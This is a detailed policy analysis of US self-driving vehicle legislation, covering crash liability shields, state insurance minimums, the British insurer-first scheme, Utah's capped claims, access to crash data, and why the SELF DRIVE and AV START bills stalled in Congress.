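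Money probably explains less. Uber spent almost $1 million and Lyft about $250,000 on lobbying over the highway bill, including the liability amendment, according to Streetsblog SF's *Uber and Lyft Want Congress to Let Them Off the Hook* (2026), which carried the same story as Short's. Uber's political action committee gave $14,500 to the campaigns of seven committee members, about $2,000 each. In New York, where an Uber-backed committee spent $8 million, Governor Hochul signed a budget on 28 May that narrowed the definition of a serious injury. But she had proposed limits on crash payouts herself, and rising insurance premiums gave her a reason apart from Uber's spending.

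Legislators who oppose a liability shield seldom vote against a large bill that contains it. The committee approved the highway bill 62–2, with three members missing the vote (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, 2026), so at least 25 of the 30 members who had opposed Fong's amendment hours earlier voted for the bill that contained it. The amendment's opponents therefore wrote to the House leaders, who could remove the provision before members voted on the whole bill.

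## Setting insurance duties and access to crash data

Each shield in the highway bill leaves a crash victim to collect from someone else, and in most crashes an insurance company pays. How much insurance a driverless vehicle must carry, and who may see its records after a crash, can therefore matter to victims as much as whom they can sue.

### Insurers as claimants and defendants

After an insurer pays its own customer for a crash, it can take over the customer's claim against whoever was at fault, which insurers call subrogation. Two claims adjusters and a police report can often settle who was at fault if a human was driving, but if software was driving, the records needed are probably held by the company that made it, which would also be the next defendant.

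Insurers also have reasons to side with defendants. Two insurers' associations endorsed the August 2026 bills for a compliance defence, even though the defence would block some insurers' own claims against carmakers. Insurers could lose premium income too, because they set premiums by the claims they expect to pay. If self-driving vehicles crash much less, the market for ordinary car insurance will shrink, and a fleet owner as rich as Alphabet may not need to buy much insurance.

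The two main insurance lobbies, the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) and the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA), want the states to keep control of insurance and liability law. NAMIC's members write 53 per cent of American car insurance, according to the *Statement of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies* (2026), which NAMIC sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in February. In January, APCIA told a House subcommittee that it opposed the SELF DRIVE draft "as currently written", while NAMIC offered to work with the sponsors, according to Claims Journal's *Thumbs Down on SELF DRIVE Act as Written, Says Industry Trades* (2026). Both feared that the preemption clause could override state insurance requirements. The February text listed insurance among the protected state powers, and NAMIC welcomed the change.

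Insurers have been asking for crash data since at least June 2017, when the Property Casualty Insurers Association of America, which later merged into APCIA, asked Congress to guarantee insurers "reasonable" access to data from self-driving cars (Carrier Management, 2017). The association repeated the request that September, when the House passed its first self-driving bill. APCIA made much the same request in *Insuring Autonomy* (2026), a July presentation to state insurance legislators.

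| What insurers asked for | Who asked | February 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| State control of insurance rules | Both | Included |
| Insurers' access to crash data | Both | Absent |
| Public figures on miles driven | Both | Included, for five to seven years |
| Reports of stalled vehicles and blocked emergency crews | Both | Absent |
| A separate insurance requirement for makers of driving systems | APCIA | Absent, so left to the states |

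Leaving insurance law to the states cost carmakers very little. A right to see crash records would have cost them more, because insurers would have used the records to sue them.

### State insurance minimums

*State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* (Smith, 2026), a survey for the Connecticut legislature, reports that 38 states have specific rules on liability coverage for autonomous vehicles. In 19 of them, the minimum is the same as for an ordinary car. No state requires more than $10 million.

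| State | Minimum liability cover | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | $25,000 per injured person, $50,000 per crash | All operation |
| Texas | $30,000 per injured person, $60,000 per crash | All operation |
| Georgia | $100,000 per injured person, $300,000 per crash | Vehicles for up to 12 passengers |
| Alabama | $100,000, $1 million or $2 million | Private cars, commercial operators and heavy commercial vehicles respectively |
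| Florida | $1 million | Robotaxi networks |
| Nevada | $1.5 million | Robotaxi networks; $5 million for testing |
| California | $5 million | Testing and approved commercial service |
| New York | $5 million per vehicle | Testing only |

The often-cited $5 million insurance requirement applies mostly to testing. Connecticut, Maine, Maryland, Vermont and Washington are among the states that require it for tests, and California is the clearest example of a state that also requires it for paid service. In New Hampshire, a company needs $5 million of cover to test a driverless car but only the ordinary $25,000 per injured person to deploy one. Deployed vehicles will probably drive many more miles than test vehicles, though a state may reasonably worry more about unproven ones.

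APCIA starts from the position that a driverless vehicle should carry the same insurance as other vehicles used for the same purpose. That would make a large difference in Texas, where a ride-hailing trip with a human driver requires $1 million of cover. According to Smith's figures, a driverless taxi there needs only $30,000 of cover for each person it injures.

If such a taxi broke the sedan driver's pelvis, the minimum policy would cover only $30,000 of her $900,000 loss. Waymo could easily pay the rest, but a small start-up or the private owner of a self-driving car might not be able to. Minimums therefore matter most when the defendant has little money. Large fleet operators would lose little from a high minimum and may even gain, since it makes entry harder for smaller rivals.

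Many states also accept self-insurance, a cash deposit, or a surety bond (a third party's guarantee to pay). A company that insures itself handles its own claims, so the injured woman would negotiate directly with the business whose vehicle hit her. No outside insurer would have examined the software before setting a price. Regulators would therefore lose a useful signal, because an insurer that refuses to cover a fleet or charges a high premium has some reason to think the fleet is dangerous.

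### How the British scheme works

Parliament took a different approach in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If the crash with the bakery's van had happened in London, the claim would go as follows.

1. The van must be a type that the government has formally recognized as able to drive itself.
2. The woman claims from the van's insurer. She has to show that the van caused the crash while driving itself, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective.
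3. The insurer pays her losses, less a share if she was partly to blame. British law requires motor insurance without any upper limit for injuries, so the policy covers the whole $900,000 or its equivalent.
4. The insurer can then claim against anyone who would have been liable to her, such as the maker of the driving system. At this stage it does have to prove a defect or carelessness.
5. If the insurer recovers more than it paid, the surplus goes to her.

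The scheme also protects people inside the vehicle, unless the crash was wholly due to their negligence in letting it drive itself when that was not appropriate. An owner who knowingly skips a safety-critical software update can lose their own cover. The insurer must still pay other victims, but it may then seek the money from the owner.

The main advantage is that the victim gets paid before the experts argue, and the argument is then between two companies that can afford it. Two parts of the scheme remain uncertain. First, the Act does not define when a vehicle "caused" a crash. If a child runs out from behind a parked truck and no driver could have stopped, a court might find that the van caused the injury or that it was merely present. Second, the insurer's claim in step 4 depends on a 1987 product liability statute, and lawyers disagree about whether it applies to software.

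The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps this insurance rule and adds a system of authorization. To be authorized, a vehicle must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. A named company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives, and a person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for the system's driving. Licensed operators are responsible for vehicles with nobody in charge on board. In June 2025, the government announced that commercial pilots would begin in spring 2026 and that the full Act would take effect in the second half of 2027. At that time, ministers had not recognized any vehicle under the 2018 Act, so no insurer had yet handled a real claim under the scheme.

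### Utah's capped version

The nearest American equivalent is S.B. 292, which Utah legislators passed in 2026. The bill, *Autonomous Systems Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), lets a person injured by a Level 4 or 5 vehicle recover from its registered owner, or from the company that dispatched it, without proving negligence or a defect. She has to prove only that the system was engaged and was a proximate cause of the injury. But she can recover no more than $100,000, including costs and legal fees, and if she recovers anything this way, she gives up all other routes to compensation.

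The capped route is a real improvement for small injuries. Suppose a lawyer has an 80 per cent chance of winning, spends $5,000 and takes a one-third fee. The lawyer can now expect to make $15,000 on the $60,000 sore-neck claim, compared with a loss of $115,000 on the software-defect claim in the earlier table. For the broken pelvis, the capped claim is worth about $25,700 to the lawyer and the defect claim about $25,000. The client would keep about $62,000 if she won the capped claim and $350,000 if she won the defect claim. Even allowing for the better odds of the capped claim, she does far better on average with the defect claim, while her lawyer earns about the same from the capped claim for much less work.

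The law also makes the defect claim harder. It bars punitive damages for Level 4 and 5 systems and gives makers a defence based on the state of the art when they built the product. It caps damages for pain and suffering at $1 million, except after a death. KPCW (2026), a Utah radio station, reported that victims must also prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. It also described separate negligence claims, but the enacted text allows these only against parties other than makers and developers.

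APCIA opposes both "blanket" immunity for makers and strict liability for owners, and Utah's law comes close to combining the two. Under the law, the private owner of a self-driving car could owe $100,000 after a crash that was not his fault, but the state requires him to carry only $30,000 of insurance per injured person. The liability provisions expire in July 2030 unless legislators renew them.

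### Why no American state has copied Britain

Britain already required unlimited injury cover, so Parliament only had to change who pays first. In Arizona the same change would give an injured person quick access to $25,000, the minimum cover there. A state would have to raise its minimums substantially before the scheme helped much, and legislators who voted for that would risk being blamed for higher premiums.

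The companies now running robotaxis don't need the scheme either. Waymo operates the fleet and makes the driving system, so an insurer that paid a victim and then sued the maker would be suing its own customer. The scheme is useful mainly for privately owned self-driving cars, and American dealers do not yet sell any Level 4 cars.

Several groups would have to agree, and each would want something in return.

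Under the British approach, the owner's insurer would pay first and bear the cost of recovering the money. APCIA lists the British Act among the possible approaches in its presentation, but in its own principles it asks for a separate insurance requirement for makers that applies whenever a Level 4 or 5 system is engaged. The maker's insurer would then pay first. Insurers might accept the British approach if they could charge for it and had a right to the crash records. They would want each state to write its own version, since both associations oppose federal insurance rules.

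Insurers could afford the experts needed for small claims that nobody brings today, so carmakers would face those claims. In exchange, carmakers might ask for a cap like Utah's.

Trial lawyers could accept a rule that pays small claims quickly, as long as the injured person could still sue the maker. They have strong reason to oppose a rule that makes the payment the exclusive remedy. APCIA is also wary of no-fault systems and compensation funds, citing fraud in existing no-fault programs.

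### What the claims data show

The best-known insurance evidence is *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), by Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues at the reinsurer Swiss Re and at Waymo. It compares liability claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles with no human driver to Swiss Re's records of claims against human drivers. Those records cover more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles, and the study adjusts them to the areas where Waymo operated.

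| | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage claims | 78 | 9 | 88 per cent |
| Bodily injury claims | 26 | 2 | 92 per cent |

The reductions were almost as large, at 86 and 90 per cent, when compared with recent car models with modern safety features. Liability claims are a better measure for this purpose than crash counts, because a car hit from behind at a red light seldom faces a liability claim.

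Two injury claims is a small count, so the true long-run figure could be as high as about seven, which would still be well below 26. The human drivers' miles also included freeway driving, which tends to produce fewer claims per mile, while Waymo drove mostly on city streets, so the comparison probably made Waymo look slightly worse than it was. However, Waymo supplied its own mileage and claims, and its employees co-wrote the study.

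A later study by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, published in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and used crash reports instead of claims. It found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries, than human drivers would have had. Outsiders can check the crash reports, which came from NHTSA's public database, but the mileage again came from the company.

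These figures describe one company's system on the roads where it operated at the time. In 2026 Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and stopped using freeways after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, Claims Journal reported. In May, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride's driving system after crashes in Texas, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). An insurer could not sensibly price Avride's risk from Waymo's record, which is one reason APCIA wants insurers to be able to identify the driving system and software in each vehicle.

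The effect on premiums could still be large. If a property claim costs $6,000 on average and an injury claim $30,000, the human drivers' claims in the Swiss Re comparison would cost about 4.9 cents a mile and Waymo's about half a cent. Over 12,000 miles a year, that is roughly $590 for the human drivers and $54 for Waymo. Claims against a rich company might well cost more, but Waymo's would have to cost about 11 times as much each to cancel the saving.

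If those numbers hold for other fleets, they weaken the makers' case for caps and immunity, because liability that costs half a cent a mile is hardly a barrier to deployment. Makers can answer that averages don't reflect the risk of a single jury award like the one in *Benavides*, or of one bad software update that causes hundreds of crashes in a week. Bad updates also worry insurers, who depend on claims being mostly independent of one another. Car insurers' bargaining position also weakens over time. They now insure nearly every vehicle on the road, but they may have little to offer a fleet that rarely crashes and can pay its own claims. Trial lawyers would have fewer crash cases, though more of them would be against defendants with money.

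### Who gets to see the crash data

After a crash with a human driver, each side can ask the driver what happened. APCIA argues that automated systems should record and reproduce their operating data "like a driver's recollection", and that regulators, insurers and the people involved should be able to get it on reasonable terms. It also wants vehicle owners to control their data and be able to share it. Owner control would help the owner's insurer, but it would not help the woman in the sedan if a robotaxi company owned the vehicle that hit her.

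California's 2012 self-driving law requires vehicles to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and manufacturers to keep it for three years. But a crash victim would normally have to sue before she could demand the data.

At the federal level, NHTSA has collected crash reports from dozens of companies since 2021 under a standing general order. The Trump administration amended the order in 2025, and Covington describes the changes as modest. NHTSA used reports filed under the order, along with video footage, when it opened its investigation of Avride.

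For vehicles at Level 3 and above, the February text from the U.S. House of Representatives would replace that order with a National Automated Vehicle Safety Data Repository. A maker would have to report a crash if the system had been engaged within the previous 30 seconds and the crash involved a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a police report, a tow truck, a pedestrian or a cyclist. The report would be due 30 days after the crash or 10 days after the maker learned of it, whichever was later. Under the current order, companies must report the most serious crashes within five days.

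The crash report would cover the time and place, the vehicles and injuries, a summary of events, and whether the vehicle was outside the conditions it was designed for. The bill does not require video, sensor logs or the software version, although NHTSA could probably ask for more in its rule. Makers would also report their mileage every quarter for five years, which NHTSA could extend by two. When that reporting ended, outside researchers would lack the mileage they need to calculate crash rates and repeat studies like Waymo's, just as the fleets grew large.

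States would lose the power to demand their own crash reports unless their law was identical to the federal one. In exchange, state and local transport agencies would get "timely" access to the repository, under federal rules that protect confidential business information. The bill gives no such access to insurance commissioners, insurers or crash victims. They would rely on the public version, and companies could ask NHTSA to withhold details from it. Tesla already claims confidentiality for the narrative part of its reports under the current order.

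Safety groups criticized the draft most sharply. Brooks, of the Center for Auto Safety, told the House subcommittee in January that it required less than NHTSA already collects, let makers hide crash details, and left out incidents that do not end in a crash. The consumer groups' letter, published by the National Association of Consumer Advocates, complained that states could no longer require video of serious crashes. Insurers made a similar complaint more mildly. In February, APCIA asked Congress to ensure that crash data "will be available when needed", according to Insurance Journal's *Safety, State Involvement Should Be Central to AV Regulation, Says Trades* (2026).

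Makers have serious arguments. Robotaxi cameras film passengers and passers-by, detailed logs could help competitors, and one federal system is cheaper than 50 state ones. Drivers also have reason to be careful about what insurers receive. In 2024, The New York Times reported that General Motors had passed customers' driving data to data brokers, which sold it to insurers, and that some customers' premiums had risen. In its principles, NAMIC asks for crash data and for data to use in "underwriting and rating", meaning pricing, in the same sentence. This makes it easier for makers to object to a modest request for crash data on privacy grounds.

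A drafter could treat crash data and pricing data separately. A bill might require the maker to give anyone with a claim from a crash the software version and the recorded data from the crash's last 30 seconds, within a fixed number of days. It could leave pricing data to privacy law. Courts can already order makers to hand over crash records in a lawsuit, so the change would mostly help people whose claims are too small to justify suing.

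Neither version is close to becoming law. The February text required the repository rule by 30 September 2026, but Congress had not enacted the bill by then. The vehicle safety package that the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved in May lists no section on such a repository (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389*, 2026). The highway bill would require incident reports for autonomous trucks and other commercial vehicles. NHTSA's order and the states' reporting rules still apply to robotaxis.

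## Getting a bill through Congress, and why the self-driving bills stalled

Members of Congress have introduced a bill on self-driving cars in every Congress since 2017. One passed the House, but none passed the Senate. The disputes over preemption, arbitration and crash data explain part of this record. Senate procedure explains much of the rest, because a few opponents can stop a bill that most members would accept.

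### Unanimous votes in 2017

The first SELF DRIVE Act went through the House quickly. When a subcommittee approved a draft in July 2017, Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, warned that members still had to deal with its "broad preemption" and wished they had done so before the vote (Pallone, in *Pallone statement at subcommittee markup*). A week later the full committee approved a new version by 54 votes to 0. Its members had received the negotiated text at about 10:30 the night before, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *House Energy & Commerce Unanimously Passes AV Bill*.

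The House took up the bill on 6 September under suspension of the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes, forbids floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. Latta said in the debate that the drafters had held more than 300 meetings (Congressional Record, 2017). He listed carmakers, technology companies, suppliers, trade associations, disability groups, state transport officials and NHTSA, but not trial lawyers, unions or consumer groups. Jan Schakowsky, the lead Democrat on the bill, supported it as a compromise that neither side would have written alone, but said Congress still had to work on "protecting access to courts when necessary". The House then passed the bill by voice vote, which does not record how each member voted.

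House support for the bill was weaker than it looked. A Democrat who disliked the preemption clause could vote yes and expect the Senate to fix the clause. The bill also left out most commercial vehicles, so the Teamsters had less reason to fight it.

### What a hold does

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the AV START Act on 4 October, also unanimously. The committee's chairman, John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, had written the bill with Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat. In November Thune "hotlined" it, asking every senator's office whether anyone would object to passing it quickly. One Republican and several Democrats objected, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Bills Stuck in Park Until 2018* (2017).

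A hold is a senator's notice of such an objection. The majority leader can still bring up the bill, but doing so is slow.

1. The leader moves to take up the bill and asks the Senate to limit debate on that motion. Senators vote two days later, and he needs 60 votes.
2. Opponents can then use up to 30 more hours.
3. The leader repeats both steps for the bill itself.

The whole process can take 60 hours of debate plus the waiting days, or well over a week of the Senate's time. In 2018 the Senate was spending up to 30 hours on each of many presidential nominees, so it could have confirmed two of them in the same time. According to the Eno Center for Transportation, the majority leader refused to bring up any bill outside a short must-pass list unless all senators agreed in advance to a time limit.

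Opponents normally need 41 senators to block a bill, but when floor time is scarce they may need only one, because the bill may then depend on unanimous consent. If each of the 100 senators had only a 2 per cent chance of objecting, and they decided independently, the chance that nobody objected would be about 13 per cent (0.98^100). Senators don't decide independently, but the calculation illustrates why a unanimous committee vote is little assurance that a bill will pass the Senate.

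Sponsors could remove some of the 2017 holds by redrafting. Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, worried that the bill would override state franchise laws for car dealers, and he seems to have withdrawn his hold after the sponsors addressed this. Ed Markey of Massachusetts wanted stronger language on defect investigations, privacy and cybersecurity, which was harder but could still be handled by redrafting. Dianne Feinstein of California said she did not want "untested autonomous vehicles on the freeways", an objection that no savings clause would have satisfied.

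### The AV START Act dies, 2018

The Senate spent December 2017 on tax cuts, government funding and disaster relief. In March 2018 Feinstein, Markey, Richard Blumenthal, Kirsten Gillibrand and Tom Udall published a letter opposing the bill over safety, security and its preemption of state and local rules. The fatal Uber crash in Tempe happened days later.

By the time Thune and Peters released their revised draft on 3 December, their only realistic chance was to attach it to a must-pass bill, a funding or renewal bill that Congress has to enact. The year-end spending bill needed 60 Senate votes with or without the self-driving provisions. If it could reach 60 without Feinstein, Blumenthal and Markey, their objections might not matter. But the Speaker and the majority leader had to agree to include the provisions, and the bill also needed 218 votes in the House and the president's signature.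 Schakowsky objected to this route and complained that the sponsors had not consulted the House.

The sponsors never got to attach their bill to a funding bill. The Senate passed a funding extension with nothing attached, and President Trump and some House Republicans balked because it had no money for a border wall (Laing, *Self-Driving Bill Hits Dead End In U.S. Senate*, 2018). Thune declared his bill dead that week but suggested that it might move with a funding bill early in the new Congress (Eno Center for Transportation, *With AV START Dead for 2018, Supporters Look to Next Congress*, 2018). Part of the government then shut down for 35 days, and the funding law that Congress passed in February 2019 had no self-driving provisions.

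### Attempts from 2019 to 2023

Democrats took control of the House in January 2019. Committee staff from both chambers circulated drafts to interested groups. The talks were stuck on arbitration in early 2020, when the pandemic took priority. Latta introduced a bill that September, too late for it to advance.

In the spring of 2021 Peters and Thune tried to add self-driving provisions to the Endless Frontier Act, a bill to fund science and technology in competition with China. The Biden administration supported the larger bill but had not endorsed the addition, according to a reposted article from The Verge. Cathy Chase, who ran Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, called the amendment "alarming" and wanted Congress to consider it as a separate bill. The law that grew out of the larger bill, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, has no self-driving provisions. Congress also did not include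 a national framework for self-driving cars in the five-year highway law of November 2021. New versions of the SELF DRIVE Act in 2021 and 2023 did not pass.

### The 2026 bills

Latta and Debbie Dingell worked together on the January 2026 draft. At a Senate hearing on 4 February, Jeff Farrah of AVIA urged senators to pass a federal framework through that year's highway bill (Farrah 2026, *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*). The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, also called the matter time-sensitive because of the highway bill (Senate Commerce Committee, *Chairman Cruz*).

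Six days later the House subcommittee considered 12 vehicle bills. It approved 11 by voice vote and the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11, with every Democrat opposed, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026). Dingell had withdrawn her sponsorship and voted no. Opposing members cited preemption and weak data reporting, according to Smart Cities Dive, and even Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the full committee, agreed that the bill needed more time. All 11 cosponsors listed on the U.S. House of Representatives bill are Republicans, and the last action on it is that February vote.

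In May the full committee instead passed the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, 48 to 1. It would require mechanical releases for electronic door latches, automatic braking that detects cyclists and motorcyclists, and federal action against misleading marketing of driver-assistance systems (Consumer Reports (2026)). The next day the House transportation committee approved the highway bill, with its rules for driverless trucks, 62 to 2. Members expected to combine the two bills.

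The Senate had no highway text of its own by June. The leaders of its public works committee blamed the number of committees that share the subject, according to Roll Call's *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators acknowledge* (2026). Cruz still hoped to include a title on autonomous vehicles, the Miami Herald's *Transportation safety technology drawing interest in Congress* (2026) reported. In July Graves put off the House vote until after the August recess. Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the Senate public works committee, then planned to use a stopgap funding bill to extend the existing highway law to 11 December (Ogozalek, 2026, *Capito eyes highway extension through Dec. 11 in spending stopgap*), and Congress did so in September.

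Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Groups that want more money for transit and safer streets had petitioned Rick Larsen of Washington, the likely chairman of the House transportation committee, to start the highway bill over. Larsen said he was "not starting from scratch" because Congress lacked the time (Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). If he keeps to that, the duties for makers of driverless trucks could return in the next bill. The Fong amendment is less likely to return, since nearly all the committee's Democrats voted against it.

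On 7 December, four days before the funding deadline, Senate leaders were assembling a large year-end package. Thune, now the majority leader, said they had to move bills together because "we are out of time" (Rosenberg (2026), *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*). Rosenberg's list of likely contents includes the defense bill, a farm bill, health care and surveillance powers, but neither the highway bill nor any self-driving measure. House Republican leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill. In November Senator Mike Rounds had expected only a stopgap into February or March (Trapnell (2026), *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). In 2018 Thune was a committee chairman who needed the leaders to make room for his bill. For a few more weeks he can make room in the Senate himself, but self-driving cars do not appear to be among his priorities.

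### Who gains when Congress does nothing

When a self-driving bill fails, crash victims keep the claims they already have under state law. A savings clause can at most preserve those claims, so a lobby that favors state injury law risks a loss whenever Congress takes up a bill.

Existing law lets NHTSA exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year per maker from safety standards that assume a human driver. The 2017 House bill would have raised the limit to 100,000, and the Senate's to about 80,000. Without a new law, makers still faced the lower limit and rules that differed by state. They therefore had to offer other groups something to get a bill, while AAJ could wait.

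AAJ did have something to gain on arbitration, where the Federal Arbitration Act favors companies. A self-driving bill was its best chance of an exception, because makers wanted the rest of the bill. But waiting could still seem sensible. If, for illustration, the limited ban in the December 2018 draft was worth 1 to AAJ, a complete ban was worth 3, and the next Congress had a 40 per cent chance of passing the complete ban, then waiting was worth 0.4 × 3, or 1.2, which is more than 1. Democrats had just won the House and were about to take over its committees. AAJ therefore had reason to expect better terms, but eight years later it has neither ban.

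Insurers and governors also benefit from inaction, because the states keep control of insurance, licensing and traffic law.

Trial lawyers have benefited from Congress's inaction, but that advantage depends on NHTSA not acting either. The agency can issue a standard for automated driving without a new statute, and such a standard could block some lawsuits, as in *Geier*. Claims Journal reports that the administration is drafting rules, so trial lawyers have less reason to wait and may soon want Congress to enact a stronger savings clause.

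### The December 2018 concession as a test

The Competitive Enterprise Institute argued that AAJ's demands were the obstacle in 2018. If so, a draft that met most of those demands should have weakened the opposition. The sponsors offered something to almost every group that had objected.

| Who objected | What they wanted | What the 3 December draft offered | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|
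| AAJ | No forced arbitration | A ban in death and injury cases, until NHTSA set standards | Called the section adequate on Monday, opposed the bill on Friday |
| Blumenthal | Arbitration only if both sides agreed after the dispute | The same limited ban | Still had concerns |
| Feinstein | No untested vehicles on freeways | More safety reporting and a yearly review of exemptions | Still had concerns |
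| Markey | Stronger rules on cybersecurity, privacy and defects | Cybersecurity studies and a data-privacy provision | Still had concerns |
| Cycling, pedestrian and consumer groups | A "vision test" for the software | Safety reports on how vehicles detect people | Consumer Watchdog still wanted the test |
| Schakowsky | Time for the House to review the text | Nothing | Opposed adding it to the spending bill |

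The theory fits Blumenthal best, because he had made arbitration his issue and the draft gave him much less than his own amendment would have. It fits Feinstein and Markey poorly, since their objections a year earlier were about road safety, privacy and hacking. Eno's report of the senators' remaining concerns is dated Wednesday 5 December, so they had probably raised them before AAJ came out against the bill, though Eno amended the report on Friday. AAJ's temporary approval of the arbitration section does not seem to have changed any of the senators' minds.

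This is an imperfect test, because AAJ turned against the bill within the week. We can't know whether Markey would have settled for a few more changes if AAJ had stayed neutral. Laing describes AAJ as a central roadblock, and Eno called its opposition a campaign that began after the committee's vote. It is reasonable to conclude that the sponsors needed AAJ's consent, or at least its silence, but that this alone would not have been enough. Even if all the parties had reached a deal, the bill would have had no spending package to be attached to once the leaders chose a clean extension.

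### How the other explanations fare

Senators' opposition to the bill began before the Uber crash in Tempe on 18 March 2018. The holds date from November 2017, and the five senators had published their letter days before the crash. The crash probably made opponents more determined and gave them a better-known example. But the ten senators who wrote to companies four days later asked about arbitration, which wouldn't have affected the family of Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian who was killed. In December Peters was still warning of a consumer backlash "if there is an accident", which suggests that he did not see Tempe as the reason for his trouble passing the bill. A more recent crash also had limited effect. A Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, and three weeks later every Republican on the House subcommittee still voted for the SELF DRIVE Act.

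Union opposition is a poor explanation for which provisions stalled. The Teamsters care most about trucks, yet the 2017 bills that stalled covered cars, and the House committee approved the truck rules in 2026 almost unanimously. Cruz said that senators had first discussed a title covering only cars, and that the Teamsters wanted trucks included. A union official at the hearing agreed. A union that expects driverless trucks anyway has good reason to want a federal rule it can influence. Union pressure may still have helped unite the subcommittee's Democrats in February, since Bloomberg Government reported that the industry had pushed the car bill "against union resistance".

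**State and city officials.** Preemption has been the most frequent complaint, raised by Pallone in July 2017, the five senators in 2018 and the Democrats in February 2026. State officials seem to have had real influence on the wording, because the February text protected more state powers than the January draft. But both parties have governors, so their influence should cross party lines, and no Republican on the subcommittee voted no, even though Legis1 reported that the National Governors Association had raised concerns. Members who object to preemption may also be thinking of lawsuits, so their public reasons don't separate the governors' influence from AAJ's. In July 2026, San Francisco's officials complained more specifically about robotaxis, which had added to traffic jams on Independence Day and malfunctioned in a power outage (DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its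 Waymo worries to Washington*). They backed Representative Mullin's bill on emergency crews, a much narrower goal than keeping federal law out.

If distrust of NHTSA stalled the bills, members who thought the agency weak or captive should have refused to let it displace the states. That fits Brooks's complaint in January 2026 that makers would not have to submit their safety cases. It also fits the change from a 54–0 committee vote in 2017, when robotaxis were mostly a promise, to a 12–11 vote in 2026, when they were in service and causing complaints. It doesn't fit 2021 and 2022, when Democrats controlled the White House and both chambers and still passed nothing. Pallone had already complained in 2017 that the bill gave NHTSA no extra money, and he voted for it anyway. Distrust seems to have added to Democrats' reluctance but not to have started it.

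Companies need a federal law less as states let them operate and NHTSA changes its own rules. This should make them lobby less for a bill or offer less to get one, but they have not lobbied less. Hilary Cain, who as a Toyota official called the 2018 failure "a missed opportunity", told the House in January 2026 that national standards were the best way to keep America ahead, by then representing the carmakers' association. Waymo and Tesla have both raised their lobbying spending.

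But the companies may be offering less than in 2018, when the bill's sponsors proposed a partial ban on forced arbitration. The 2026 bill has none. Republican control of Congress may be the reason, though manufacturers also have other ways to get some of what they wanted in 2018. In June NHTSA proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars (Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). If it does the same for the other controls, cars without them will need no exemption, and the 2,500 limit on exempt cars will no longer matter. But the agency can't easily override a city that refuses to allow robotaxis, so companies still have a strong reason to want preemption, the part of the bill that Democrats like least.

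The bills had different opponents at different times, and Senate procedure required sponsors to satisfy nearly all of them at once. The trial lawyers' account is the strongest single explanation for 2018, but it doesn't explain Feinstein's opposition. Preemption and party loyalty better explain the February 2026 vote.

### An order of work for a negotiator

The sponsors in 2017 won votes before they looked for their opponents. Peters told Laing that the House's speed caused trouble in the Senate, because people saw the bill moving and decided they had better get involved. A negotiator could instead look for opponents before seeking votes.

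1. **Ask likely opponents for text before the first vote.** Latta's list of meetings in 2017 omitted the groups that later caused the most difficulty. A group that has to write down the clause it would accept is also less able to raise a new demand later.
2. **Sort the objections.** Wicker's concern about dealers needed only drafting. Feinstein's needed either a real limit on where the vehicles could drive or a plan to pass the bill without her.
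3. **Settle preemption, the savings clause and arbitration together.** AAJ's approval of the arbitration section in 2018 depended on the preemption sections staying acceptable. Negotiators who trade one clause at a time give each group several chances to reopen the deal.
4. **Exchange concessions for public support of the whole bill.** The 2018 sponsors put their offer in a published draft, and AAJ answered with approval of one section. They could have made the arbitration ban conditional on a signed letter supporting the complete text. AAJ might have refused, but the sponsors would have learned that before they had given anything away.
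5. **Bring in the other chamber.** Schakowsky had sponsored the House bill, and by December 2018 she was arguing against the Senate's. Her support would have mattered most if leaders had considered adding the bill to a package.
6. **Choose the must-pass bill early, and get the leaders' agreement.** The choice in 2018 was a spending bill that its managers later stripped down. The highway bill looked safer in 2026, and then Congress extended the old law instead. A second choice is worth having, with text short enough to fit in it.
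7. **Finish before an election that may change control.** The last attempt in 2018 came a month after Democrats had won the House. Opponents who expect to gain power have every reason to wait for January.

This order is slow, and a maker that can deploy under state law may lose interest in the meantime. A negotiator who invites every group to write a clause may also end up with a bill that nobody can pass. To protect its own priorities, Consumer Reports urged Congress in May 2026 to pass the vehicle safety provisions separately if the highway bill stalled. Sponsors of a liability rule could likewise prepare a separate bill, though it would need its own floor time.

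### Early signs of failure

A unanimous vote is a poor sign that a bill will succeed when members voice reservations about its central clause. Pallone warned about preemption seven weeks before the House passed its bill, and the Senate argued about preemption for the next year.

Losing a sponsor from the other party is a much worse sign. Dingell represents an area where carmakers are based and had worked on the subject since 2017. Her withdrawal meant that even a Democrat with local reasons to support the bill could not defend its text. She withdrew within five weeks of the joint draft and before any vote, when Latta could still have stopped and renegotiated.

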